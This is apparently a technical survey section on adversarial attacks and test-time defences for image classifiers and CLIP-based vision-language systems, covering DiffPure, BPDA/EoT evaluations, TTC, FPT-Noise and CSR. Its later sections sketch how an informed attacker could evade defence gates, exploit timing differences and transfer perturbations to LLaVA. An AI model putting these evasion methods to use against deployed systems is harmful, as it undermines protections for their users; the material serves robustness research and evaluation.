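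Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and others, uses a generator $G$ to turn a vector $z$ into an image. At test time, it searches for the $z$ that minimises $\|G(z) - x\|^2$ and classifies $G(z)$ instead of $x$. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect search would leave unchanged. The actual search often lost the perturbation, so they needed a second attack based on BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of handwritten digits. Much of the remaining protection therefore seems to have come from errors in the search.

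### How DiffPure works

DiffPure, which Nie and others proposed in 2022, relies on a diffusion model. To train one, a program adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to clean images and teaches a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ to predict that noise:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,\varepsilon}\,\big\| \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,\; t\big)\big\|^2 .$$

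The time $t$ runs up to 1,000, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the noise increases with $t$. The training target is the noise the program has just added, so training needs no labels.

DiffPure has three stages:

1. **Add noise.** The image becomes $x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,\varepsilon$ for a chosen time $t^*$.
2. **Denoise.** The program works back from $t^*$ to 0, using
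$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z_t ,$$
where $\alpha_t = \bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ and $\sigma_t z_t$ is a little fresh noise.
3. **Classify.** An ordinary classifier labels the result.

On CIFAR-10, $t^*$ is 100. With the usual noise schedule, $\bar\alpha_{100}$ is about 0.9, so the image's contrast falls by about 5% and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, about five times the attacker's limit of eight levels. Adding more noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the image.

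The noise hides the perturbation less well than this comparison suggests. A perturbation of eight levels at all 3,072 coordinates has an L2 length of about 443 levels, or 420 after the shrinking, while the noise in any single direction has a standard deviation of only 41. The noisy copies of the clean and attacked images are therefore centred about ten standard deviations apart. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) similarly criticise DiffPure for assuming that noise brings clean and attacked images close together, when the remaining differences are often noticeable.

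Most of the protection must then come from the denoiser. In a simplified model, suppose clean images vary along some direction with Gaussian variance $v$, and an ideal denoiser works in a single step. If the attacker moves the input by one unit in that direction, the purified image moves on average by

$$h = \frac{\bar\alpha v}{\bar\alpha v + 1 - \bar\alpha} .$$

With $\bar\alpha = 0.9$ and pixels scaled from −1 to 1, the denoiser passes on 99% of a change along a direction in which natural images have a standard deviation of 3, and less than 1% if the standard deviation is 0.03. It acts like a soft version of the projection $P$ in the reconstruction example. An informed attacker would use directions in which natural images already vary a lot, which in photographs are mostly broad patterns of light and colour.

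### Getting a usable gradient

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) identifies unstable gradients, memory use and randomness as the obstacles to attacking a diffusion purifier. Earlier purifiers raised the same problems, but in a diffusion purifier the chain of denoising steps amounts to thousands of network layers.

Nie et al. reduced memory use with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time. The gradient is exact in theory, but solving the equation numerically introduces errors.

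Gradient checkpointing saves memory without that approximation. The program keeps a few intermediate results and recomputes the others as needed. Kang and colleagues use a segment-wise version.

1. Run the purifier and store only the image after each step.
2. Take the last step, recompute it from its stored input, and keep the network's internal values this time.
3. Pass the gradient back through that step, then free the memory.
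4. Do the same for the step before, until the gradient reaches the original input.

Each step adds its fresh noise to the result, so the noise doesn't affect that step's derivative once the input is known. Storing a hundred CIFAR-10 images takes little more than a megabyte. Kang and colleagues report nearly constant memory use for up to 1,000 steps, on a graphics card that could not handle 30 with the ordinary method.

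Checkpointing saves no time. With 200 attack iterations, 20 random runs per iteration and 100 denoising steps per run, the evaluator must differentiate through 400,000 steps for each image. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a rate of 16 images a day for one attack on a diffusion purifier, run on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

Lee and Kim, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, reduce the computation needed for the attack by using a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker differentiates through this shorter process. The resulting gradient is approximate, but unlike one computed by treating the purifier as the identity function, it still reflects what the denoiser removes.

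For the vanishing gradients, Kang and colleagues add a second term to the attacker's objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}_c + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[a(t)\, d(x_t, x'_t)\big] .$$

Here $x_t$ is the image at time $t$ while DiffPure adds noise, $x'_t$ is the image at the same time during denoising, $d$ is a distance and $a(t)$ is a weight. The extra term supplies a gradient at points all along the chain. The attack uses this term to make the purifier reconstruct the image badly, whereas the joint-loss attacks on SOAP used their second term to leave the purifier with nothing to correct. Spreading the term across all times worked better than using it only in the first or last third.

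To deal with the randomness, Li and colleagues used EoT with 20 runs per iteration and found that 40 made no difference.

### Re-evaluations of DiffPure

The table gives DiffPure's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a single run of the defence at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The classifiers are two sizes of Wide-ResNet, neither adversarially trained.

| Attack | Source of the gradient | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
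|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Identity | 81.45 | 81.40 |
| AutoAttack, original evaluation | Adjoint method | 70.64 | 71.29 |
| PGD and EoT, Lee and Kim | Shortened purifier | 46.84 | 51.13 |
| DiffAttack | Segment-wise backpropagation | 46.88 | 45.31 |
| PGD and EoT, Li and colleagues | Full purifier, checkpointed | | 45.83 |

Four of the figures in the last column come from a list by Li and colleagues. The list appears to refer to the larger classifier, because the original result it gives, 71.29%, matches that network's.

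The defence is essentially the same in every row, so the fall from about 81% to about 46% mostly reflects errors in the earlier attacks. Lee and Kim isolated one of these errors by running PGD with EoT on the smaller classifier with two kinds of gradient. Accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shortened purifier. The choice of attack also mattered, since AutoAttack with gradients from the shortened purifier still left accuracy at 63.60%.

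The adjoint method caused the same problem with SODEF. Lee and Kim measured 57.76% robust accuracy with adjoint gradients but 49.28% with direct ones. The classifier scored 53.69% without SODEF, so numerical error in the adjoint gradients had made SODEF appear to improve robustness when it reduced it.

Li and colleagues ran their attack for 200 iterations on 512 images and repeated the test three times. Doubling the iterations gave 46.16% instead of 45.83%, so the attack had probably converged. DiffAttack had reached almost the same figure with its extra loss term, which suggests that accurate gradients and enough averaging matter more than the choice of loss. The DiffAttack figures are rough, though. All nine results that Kang and colleagues give for this version of DiffPure, including three on ImageNet, are multiples of 1/64. If the test used only 64 images, the standard error is about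 six points, which is still small compared with a fall of 24 points.

On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffAttack reduced the accuracy of three classifiers behind DiffPure from between 41% and 44% to between 28% and 33%.

Once the gradients are good enough, the remaining differences in accuracy between purifiers better reflect the strength of the defences. GDMP, a variant that keeps the purified image close to the input, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% in Lee and Kim's test, well below DiffPure. Li and colleagues also tested Shi and colleagues' self-supervised purifier and measured 4.56%, close to the 3.7% that Croce and colleagues had found for SOAP. DiffPure's 46% is a real improvement, since the classifier scores zero without it.

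The long chain of denoising steps contributed little to that improvement. Li and colleagues replaced the sampler with DDIM, which adds no fresh noise and can take much larger steps. Robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 steps and 41.41% with one. DiffPure's many steps had therefore mainly increased the computation needed to attack it. The original sampler scored four or five points higher, possibly because it adds fresh noise.

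DiffBreak, by Kassis and others (2025), uses a different threat model. It makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, instead of limiting the change to each pixel. *TARO* reports that this attack reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, while TARO's own purifier was much more robust. The result fits the simplified model, in which broad changes survive denoising. But it isn't directly comparable with the results in the table, because the attack wasn't held to the limit of 8/255.

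### One query or ten

A random defence may classify the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Let $p_i$ be the probability that it gets attacked image $i$ right on a single run. If the runs are independent and the attacker may submit each image $k$ times, needing only one error, the two measures of accuracy over $N$ images are

$$\text{single run: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i, \qquad k \text{ runs: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^k .$$

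An image with $p_i = 0.9$ looks fairly safe, but it survives ten submissions only 35% of the time.

Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, measured both on CIFAR-10 with the smaller Wide-ResNet. They used DiffHammer, an attack that looks for the random purification paths on which the defence is vulnerable and concentrates on them, whereas EoT weights all paths equally, including those on which the attack is unlikely to succeed. The comparison includes ADBM, Li and colleagues' own purifier, a diffusion model fine-tuned on attacked images. FlowPure uses a related kind of generative model instead of a diffusion model. The first figure in each cell is the average accuracy of a single run, and the second is the share of images classified correctly on all ten runs.

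| Defence | No attack | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.99 / 73.69 | 89.10 / 72.25 | 71.74 / 41.40 | 40.64 / 17.70 |
| ADBM | 91.93 / 78.77 | 89.08 / 72.59 | 65.25 / 36.26 | 32.35 / 13.15 |
| FlowPure, random version | 89.60 / 74.59 | 88.81 / 72.79 | 73.95 / 46.09 | 43.12 / 21.87 |

Even without an attack, a classifier defended by DiffPure misclassified about 26% of images at least once in ten tries, while the undefended classifier misclassified only 4.19%.

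The second figure is fair for a content filter that lets people resubmit a rejected image, because an attacker needs only one success. It is too harsh for a system that gives the attacker a single attempt. A defender could also take a majority vote over several runs, which would remove many of the occasional errors but multiply the computation.

ADBM did worse than DiffPure under DiffHammer, though Li and colleagues had found it more than five points better under their own attack. The two studies used different settings, so it is hard to tell which ranking is right. A lead of a few points under one attack is weak evidence that one purifier is more robust than another.

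The gap between one run and ten also raises the question of whether these defences remove perturbations or only make them unreliable. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who could account exactly for the defence's random choices. It concludes that diffusion purifiers owe their robustness to randomness and cannot purify adversarial perturbations. FlowPure's results support this conclusion. Two deterministic versions, trained to undo particular attacks, scored above 91% against those attacks when the attacker did not know about the purifier, but just over 1% under DiffHammer.

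### Where the identity stand-in fails

Papers often report BPDA with the identity as their adaptive attack, which can be misleading. In the table above, DiffPure scores 71.74% under BPDA but 40.64% under DiffHammer. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the identity more directly with the purifier's real gradient. They used each on the backward pass to compute perturbations through a purifier with three denoising steps, then tested these perturbations on other purifiers in front of a standard ResNet-50, with a budget of 4/255. The table below gives the attacker's success rate in per cent on 500 images, so higher numbers mean a weaker defence.

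| Purifier | Attack on the classifier alone | Identity gradient | Real gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| JPEG compression | 19.4 | 54.2 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 15.8 | 63.6 |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 15.8 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense | 6.0 | 22.6 | 69.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 48.6 | 80.8 |
| SSNI | 6.2 | 64.0 | 91.2 |

The last five are diffusion purifiers. An evaluator who stopped testing after the identity gradient would have concluded that DiffPure withstood an adaptive attack 84% of the time.

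Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by how much each purifier changes a clean image. Filters and JPEG return something close to their input, whereas diffusion purifiers redraw parts of it. In the simplified model, using the identity amounts to setting $h$ to 1 in every direction, so the attacker puts effort into changes that the denoiser will erase. The identity worked fairly well against SSNI, however. SSNI adjusts its noise to each image and had the highest clean accuracy of the group, so it may leave many images nearly unchanged.

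Because Wang and colleagues computed every perturbation through a diffusion purifier, the first two rows do not test BPDA on the filters. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests this more directly on images of web-shop pages intended for an AI agent. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% when attackers did not know about it, and fell to 8.3% when the attacks included BPDA through the compression step. The test covered only 60 pages and counted the worst of several perturbations for each, but the drop is too large for sampling error to explain.

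A recent audio defence shows why the match between attack and purifier matters. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan protect detectors of synthetic speech by lightly purifying each recording and measuring how far the detector's score moves. If the score moves too much, the defence purifies the recording again, more strongly. Otherwise it uses the original recording.

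Their adaptive attack treated the whole purification procedure as the identity when computing gradients, because differentiating through the diffusion model took too much computation. The resulting gradient contains no information about how to keep the score shift below the threshold, which would avoid the strong purification. The identity is also a closer approximation to the simpler defences in the comparison, such as rounding the sound wave to fewer levels, than to diffusion purification. The test therefore probably favours the diffusion purifiers.

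Kayhan and Yan add the detector's error rates on clean and attacked recordings, so lower totals are better. Under the adaptive attack, their defence scored 14.17% on one detector, compared with 15.83% for the best simple transformation and 18.33% for DiffPure. The test set is small, so the lead over the simple transformation is about two recordings. On another detector, their defence scored 25.00%, worse than rounding at 20.00%. To support the claim that the defence remains effective under adaptive attack, they would need to test it against an attack that uses gradients through the diffusion model, or at least through a shortened version of it.

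### Comparison with adversarial training

Li and colleagues compared purifiers with adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10. They attacked the purifiers with their own method and the classifiers with AutoAttack, using budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity, 12 in L1 and 1 in L2. The first row shows the classifier with the highest L-infinity robustness. All figures are percentages from a single run.

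| Model | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier | 93.25 | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 |
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

At the L-infinity budget, adversarial training leads purification by at least 23 points. The gap widens if the attacker can try again, because the adversarially trained classifier's output is the same every time, while DiffPure fell to 17.70% over ten runs under DiffHammer. That classifier was trained on about 50 million diffusion-generated images. For this threat model, diffusion models have so far been more useful for generating training images than for purifying inputs.

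Purification did better than the trained classifiers under the L1 and L2 budgets. Those classifiers had been trained only on L-infinity attacks, so the comparison favours a defence that was not built around one norm. It does not show how purification would compare with a classifier trained on all three norms. A defender who cannot retrain the classifier, or cannot predict the kind of attack, still has a reason to use a purifier.

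Li and colleagues also tested attackers without access to gradients on photographs of house numbers. Averaged over four attacks, DiffPure scored 92.20% and the best adversarially trained classifier 81.38%. Three of the attacks work by comparing the system's answers to slightly different images, and the randomness in DiffPure's answers disrupts that comparison. The fourth used perturbations computed on an undefended classifier. Neither approach is well suited to attacking a diffusion purifier.

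Collaert and colleagues conclude that no purifier they tested is practical against an attacker with full access, and they recommend more attention to attackers who don't know about the purifier. But such an attacker may guess that one is present. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations through their three-step purifier, and these fooled the five other diffusion purifiers between 58% and 91% of the time, even though the attack had no access to them. Perturbations computed through a mean filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. An attacker who knows the classifier may therefore be able to defeat a hidden diffusion purifier by computing perturbations through a public diffusion model.

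## Test-time defences for vision-language encoders

CLIP is a pair of neural networks, an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder, that researchers at OpenAI trained on 400 million images with their captions. Training raises the cosine similarity between an image's features and those of its own caption, and lowers its similarity to other captions. CLIP can then sort images into classes that nobody labelled for it, a procedure known as zero-shot classification. For each class $k$, the user writes a caption such as "a photo of a frog" and computes its features $u_k$. The prediction is the class whose caption is closest to the image:

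$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_k \cos(f(x), u_k).$$

The caption features act as a classification head, so PGD can attack CLIP in the usual way. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) report in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* that ten steps of PGD with a budget of only 1/255 cut CLIP's average accuracy on 16 datasets from 61.51% to 2.70%. TeCoA, which fine-tunes the encoder on attacked images, raised accuracy under attack to 26.54% but lowered clean accuracy to 40.25%.

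Several groups have therefore tried to defend CLIP at test time without changing its weights. Their defences have a gate, which uses a label-free score to flag suspected attack images, and a response, which alters the flagged images.

### The test-time counterattack

Xing, Zhao and Sebe call their defence the test-time counterattack, or TTC. With its default settings, it works as follows.

1. Add uniform random noise $n$ of up to 4/255 to each pixel and measure how far the features move, relative to their length:
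$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|} .$$
2. If this drift is 0.2 or more, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy copy.
3. Otherwise, start from $\delta = n$ and take two gradient steps that increase $\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|$, keeping $\delta$ within 4/255.
4. Average the starting noise and the perturbation after each step, with weights proportional to $e^{2j}$ for step $j$. The last step gets 87% of the weight.
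5. Add the average to the image and classify the result.

SOAP and the reverse attack search for an image with a low self-supervised loss, whereas TTC only moves the features away from their original values. This can help if the original features are wrong, but it can damage a clean image, so TTC depends heavily on its gate.

The gate relies on what Xing and colleagues call false stability. When they added weak noise to images attacked with PGD, the features moved less than those of clean images. Their explanation is that PGD follows the direction to which the encoder is most sensitive, while random noise has only a tiny component in that direction. But random noise has a tiny component in any single direction, for clean images too. For small noise of up to $\epsilon$, the average squared drift is

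$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+n) - f(x)\|^2 \approx \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\, \|J(x)\|_F^2 ,$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. False stability requires the attack to reach a point where this sum is smaller, and following a steep direction does not guarantee that. The effect does appear in their measurements, but the argument gives no reason to expect it from every attack.

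TTC raised average accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 2.70% to 39.17%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.51% to 59.75%. Versions of HD and the anti-adversary defence reached 13.81% and 12.01%. Neither defence had improved its static model in the tests by Croce and colleagues. At 4/255, TTC scored 20.63%, but Xing and colleagues had increased the number of steps from two to five for that test. A defender would have to know the attacker's budget to do the same. With five steps, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.69% to 34.00%.

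PCAM, one of the 16 datasets, inflates the average gain. The task is to decide whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, so guessing would be right half the time, and undefended CLIP scores 52.02% on clean images. PGD lowers this to 0.08% by flipping nearly every correct answer, and TTC raises it back to 52.85%. Any change that made the answers on attacked images random would do about as well. PCAM contributes 3.3 points of the 36.5-point average gain.

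The gate also misses many attacks that were not designed to evade it. On CIFAR-10, raising the drift threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 increased accuracy under attack from 28.75% to 50.10%, so many attacked images must have had a drift between the two values. On ImageNet, TTC's clean accuracy was 49.39%, compared with 59.34% for random noise alone, which suggests that the gate makes the opposite error there and TTC counterattacks many clean images.

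All of these results come from transfer attacks. The attacker has CLIP's weights and gradients but doesn't know what the user does at test time.

### Stronger noise reverses the signal

*FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and others, 2025) uses nearly the opposite signal. It measures how far an image's features drift under noise of 4/255 and under noise of 32/255, then subtracts the first drift from the second. If the difference exceeds 0.32 of the length of the original features, it treats the image as attacked. It then responds with the same objective as TTC, adjusting the amount of noise to each image. Attacks tend to shorten the feature vector, so below the threshold the defence applies the full response only if doing so lengthens the vector by more than 12.5%, and otherwise weakens the response. Finally, it combines predictions from flipped and cropped copies of the image.

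In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) explain how both signals can exist. They found that attacked images drift slightly less than clean ones under weak noise but much more under strong noise. The same reversal appeared with Gaussian noise, changes of colour and geometry, and attack budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They suggest that an attack moves features into a small, fragile region, and that strong noise pushes them out of it while weak noise does not.

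They use the drift under strong noise as a gate for other defences. Replacing TTC's gate with this one raised the average of clean and attacked accuracy from 65.7% to 71.4% on eight datasets of similar-looking classes, under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. Using the gate with AOM, a defence by Tong and others that moves an image's features towards the average features of its noisy copies, raised the same measure from 68.4% to 73.2%.

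In the same experiment, adding random noise of up to 48/255 to every image, with no gate and no optimisation, gave an average of 63.0%, less than three points below TTC with its original gate. Much of these defences' benefit therefore seems to come from the fragility of the perturbations that PGD finds on undefended CLIP. An attacker can use EoT to make perturbations less fragile. Doing so might also help with the gate, because a perturbation that keeps the features near the wrong caption under strong noise will have a low drift.

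Malik and colleagues also found that the separation between clean and attacked images largely disappears in adversarially trained versions of CLIP, so a defender can't rely on the gate after making the encoder more robust. This fits the idea that the signal comes from a fragile encoder and the attacks that suit it.

Averaged over the 16 datasets, FPT-Noise's accuracy was 55.11% under PGD at 1/255 and 56.86% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack was the stronger attack on undefended CLIP, reducing accuracy to 0.07%, compared with 2.70% under PGD. FPT-Noise may do better against AutoAttack because AutoAttack's images lie just past the decision boundary. Images left unperturbed by failed attacks caused a similar reversal with the reverse attack, but they can explain little here because AutoAttack almost never failed.

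TTC did much worse in the same test, scoring 6.89% under AutoAttack. An experiment on FPT-Noise suggests the gate is the reason. When Deng and colleagues replaced their threshold with TTC's, accuracy fell from 55.11% to 46.72% under PGD, but from 56.86% to 10.38% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack images seem to lack the false stability that TTC's gate detects, even though AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid it.

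The FPT-Noise figures need independent confirmation. In the AutoAttack results, the HD column matches undefended CLIP on every dataset, for both clean and attacked images, so HD was probably not running. According to a note under the results, the FPT-Noise column "uses TTC data from logs". The experiment that removes parts of the defence keeps the flipped and cropped copies, which alone gave CLIP 33.28% in the tests by Xing and colleagues, so it is hard to tell how much the noise and the gate add.

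### Contrastive spectral rectification

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, give the response a target. Their defence, CSR, makes a blurred copy $x_{\text{low}}$ by weakening the image's middle and high frequencies, which carry edges and fine texture. The gate measures

$$C(x) = \cos\big(f(x),\, f(x_{\text{low}})\big) .$$

If $C(x)$ is at least 0.85, CLIP classifies the original image unchanged. Otherwise, CSR searches for a correction $\delta$ of at most 4/255 that increases

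$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta), f(x_{\text{low}})\big) - \cos\big(f(x+\delta), f(x)\big) .$$

The first term pulls the features towards those of the blurred copy, and the second pushes them away from where they started. The search runs for three iterations and keeps the candidate with the highest value. CSR uses no random numbers. The next table compares it with the two earlier defences on ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP encoders. Accuracies are percentages averaged over 16 datasets. The attack is ten-step PGD at 1/255 on undefended CLIP.

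| Defence | Sign of an attack | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Low drift under weak noise | 61.51 | 59.75 | 2.70 | 39.17 |
| FPT-Noise | Drift grows sharply with stronger noise | 61.51 | 60.39 | 2.70 | 55.11 |
| CSR | Blurring changes the features | 60.5 | 60.1 | 3.3 | 40.6 |

Each row comes from the paper that proposed the defence, so small differences between rows mean little. The results also depend on the encoder. Nie and colleagues report 58.1% for CSR and 24.5% for TTC on ViT-B/16, their default encoder, which divides the image into smaller patches.

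They justify the gate by arguing that effective attacks need middle and high frequencies, where about 90% of the classification gradient's energy lies. When they restricted an attack to low frequencies, it needed a budget of 16/255 to do the damage that a high-frequency attack did at 2/255. This comparison is useful because it estimates how much more budget an attack needs to avoid the directions that the defence monitors. If the eightfold increase carried over to an attack on CSR, a purely low-frequency attack would be too weak at 4/255. But the attacker doesn't have to avoid higher frequencies entirely, since the gate allows some change there.

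Nie and colleagues also offer a proof that attacking and keeping $C(x)$ high are in conflict. Let $P$ be the operation that keeps only what the blur removes, and $J$ the encoder's derivatives. They derive

$$\langle g_{\text{low}}, \delta \rangle \approx -\|J P \delta\|^2 ,$$

where $g_{\text{low}}$ is the direction that brings the features of the image and its blurred copy together, and conclude that the product must be negative. It is zero, however, whenever $P\delta$ is zero or the encoder ignores it. The derivation assumes a high-frequency perturbation from the start, so it can't show that an attacker has to use one. It also drops a term for the clean image's own high frequencies, which could have either sign.

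The assumption fails for a colour attack that adjusts the whole image's colours along smooth curves. Blurring preserves this change, so the blurred copy is misleading too. Although the attack used no knowledge of CSR, it reduced CSR's score on ImageNet to 3.7%, compared with 2.2% for undefended CLIP. The attack has no L-infinity limit, so we can't infer from this result how effective a low-frequency attack would be at 4/255.

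### The attack's objective changes the result

Some of CSR's robust accuracy scores are higher than its clean accuracy. This should be impossible, because a perturbation of zero is always within the attack budget. On photographs of aircraft, undefended CLIP is 23.1% accurate on clean images, and CSR lowers this to 22.7%. After a PGD attack at 1/255, CSR's accuracy rises to 31.2%, so the attack caused fewer errors than leaving the images unchanged would have.

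Nie and colleagues found similar results at 4/255 and suggest that attacked images contain information about the decision boundary that CSR can use. A rough calculation shows how this could work. Ignoring normalisation, CSR moves the features in the direction $f(x_{\text{low}}) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the attacked image. If blurring removes the attack, $f(x_{\text{low}})$ is close to the clean features $z$.

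- An attack that lowers the similarity to the correct caption gives $f(x') \approx z - a\,u_y$ for some $a > 0$. CSR then moves the features along $+a\,u_y$, straight towards the correct caption.
- A targeted attack gives $f(x') \approx z + a\,u_k$ for a wrong class $k$. CSR moves along $-a\,u_k$, which weakens the wrong class but does nothing for the correct one.
- A label-free attack moves the features away from $z$ in whatever direction is easiest. CSR can at best bring them back to $z$, where the image is as easy or hard to classify as it was before.

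The first attacker uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation reveals that label to the defence. If this explanation is right, CSR should do best against the first kind of attack, and it does. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet with ViT-B/16 at 4/255. FARE is a version of CLIP that Schlarmann and others fine-tuned on attacked images, and it runs no defence at test time. Clean accuracy is 48.0% for FARE, 40.9% for TTC and 62.5% for CSR.

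| Attacker's aim | Method | FARE | TTC | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move away from the correct caption | PGD | 46.2 | 2.7 | 60.3 |
| Move away from the correct caption | APGD | 45.9 | 0.3 | 60.1 |
| Reach a chosen wrong class | PGD | 46.7 | 25.4 | 46.9 |
| Reach a chosen wrong class | PGD with a score-difference loss | 46.3 | 6.8 | 46.4 |
| Reach a chosen wrong class | APGD | 46.3 | 6.2 | 45.0 |
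| Move away from the original features | PGD | 46.6 | 10.2 | 49.7 |
| Move away from the original features | APGD | 46.0 | 1.6 | 47.6 |

Nie and colleagues call the APGD rows AutoAttack, but they ran only the APGD part of it. CSR does slightly worse than FARE against targeted APGD, at 45.0% compared with 46.3%, although Nie and colleagues conclude that it is consistently superior across all these objectives. Because the attacker chooses the objective, it is fairer to compare each model's lowest score in the table. CSR's 14-point lead under ordinary PGD then disappears, and it scores 45.0% to FARE's 45.9%. CSR's clear advantage is its clean accuracy, which is more than 14 points higher.

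TTC follows a different pattern, scoring highest against targeted PGD (25.4%), so the ranking of the objectives depends on the defence. Most of that score seems to reflect a weak attack, since targeted APGD reduces it to 6.2%. The targeted PGD loss flattens once CLIP is confident in the wrong class, and the search may then stall. FARE's scores, by contrast, all lie within 0.8 points of each other. The attacks on FARE were aimed at the model under test, while those on TTC and CSR were aimed at an encoder without its defence.

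All seven attacks use an objective that contains only the bare encoder's features, $f(x+\delta)$, and not the gate or the response. An informed attacker could still use any of these attacks unchanged, so at this budget robust accuracy against such an attacker is at most 45.0% for CSR and 0.3% for TTC. An adaptive attack could barely lower TTC's accuracy further, but we can't tell from the table whether CSR would keep most of its 45% or lose nearly all of it.

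### How an informed attacker could proceed

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work broke test-time defences with adaptive attacks. In an appendix they write down such an attack on TTC, but they report no results for it. It replaces the counterattack with a single step and maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_c\Big(f\big(x' + n + \eta\, \nabla_n \|f(x'+n) - f(x')\|\big),\, y\Big),$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image and $\eta$ is the step size. This does aim at the output of the defence, unlike the joint-loss attacks on SOAP. But unlike BPDA, it uses the approximation on the forward pass too, which can make an attack much weaker. It also leaves out the gate and doesn't average over the random noise.

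A stronger test would apply BPDA to all of TTC, with EoT over perhaps 16 random starts. TTC needs only about four passes through the encoder per image, so 100 iterations of this attack would take about 6,400 passes per image. Croce and colleagues used more than 110,000 per image against SOAP, so the compute required is not a good reason to leave the attack out.

An attacker can also try to get past the gate in a gated defence. If CSR accepts an image, CLIP classifies it without repair. The attacker then faces the same problem as with a detector, and could use a thresholded penalty or orthogonal steps to keep $C$ at 0.85 or more. Blurring is linear, so $C$ has an exact gradient. Nie and colleagues report that the gate separates clean images from PGD images with an AUROC above 0.95 on every dataset, but those attackers had no reason to keep $C$ high.

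Getting past TTC's gate is nearly as useful to an attacker, because the image then receives only weak random noise. With that noise alone, CLIP's average accuracy under PGD at 1/255 was 3.86%. The attacker would need a perturbation that fools CLIP and leaves the features as sensitive to noise as those of a clean image. The threshold experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that ordinary PGD often produces such a perturbation without optimising for that sensitivity.

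An attacker could again use BPDA against CSR's response, and would not need EoT because the defence is deterministic. Nie and colleagues report that CSR takes about 26 milliseconds for an attacked image on one consumer graphics card, so running it for a thousand attack iterations would take about half a minute per image. They tested many kinds of attack on CSR, but none that included CSR in its objective.

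### The case for an unaware attacker

The designers of these defences assume that the attacker knows CLIP but not the defence, because anyone can download CLIP's weights, while a company that uses CLIP can secretly add a step of its own. An attacker may also compute perturbations once and post the images online, where many different systems will process them. Xing and colleagues follow earlier work on CLIP in testing under this assumption. Other researchers have similarly assumed that the attacker doesn't know the captions, which the user also chooses privately.

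The assumption is most convincing for systems built on CLIP. LLaVA, which answers questions about images, uses a CLIP encoder to process them. Attackers can compute perturbations on the public encoder and try them on such a system without access to the rest of it. Nie and colleagues tested CSR in this setting with V-Attack, their own earlier method, at a budget of 16/255. CSR raised LLaVA's captioning score from 21.3% to 64.3%, while TTC raised it to 24.1%. On Qwen2.5-VL, which has a separately trained encoder, CSR raised captioning accuracy from 18.0% to 57.0% under another transfer attack. The LLaVA tests used 300 images, enough to establish gains this large. A defender who expects people to reuse existing attack tools has good reason to want this protection.

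Such tests can only support claims about images made without knowledge of the defence. They can show that CLIP with CSR resists attacks computed on CLIP, but not that CSR makes CLIP robust. The narrower claim holds only as long as attackers don't learn or guess what the defender is doing. That is a poor assumption for a published method, since the papers give the algorithms and default thresholds, and the code for TTC and CSR is public. If many users adopted one of these defences, attackers would have good reason to include it in their calculations by default. They might not need to know which defence a system uses, since perturbations computed through one diffusion purifier have worked against others that the attacker never saw.

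CSR's response time may also reveal whether an image passed the gate. CSR takes about 4 milliseconds for a clean image and 26 for an attacked one, because it runs the repair only when the gate flags the image. An attacker who can submit images and time the replies could adjust the perturbation until the delay disappears. Running the repair on every image and discarding it when unnecessary would hide the difference, but the defence would lose much of its speed advantage.

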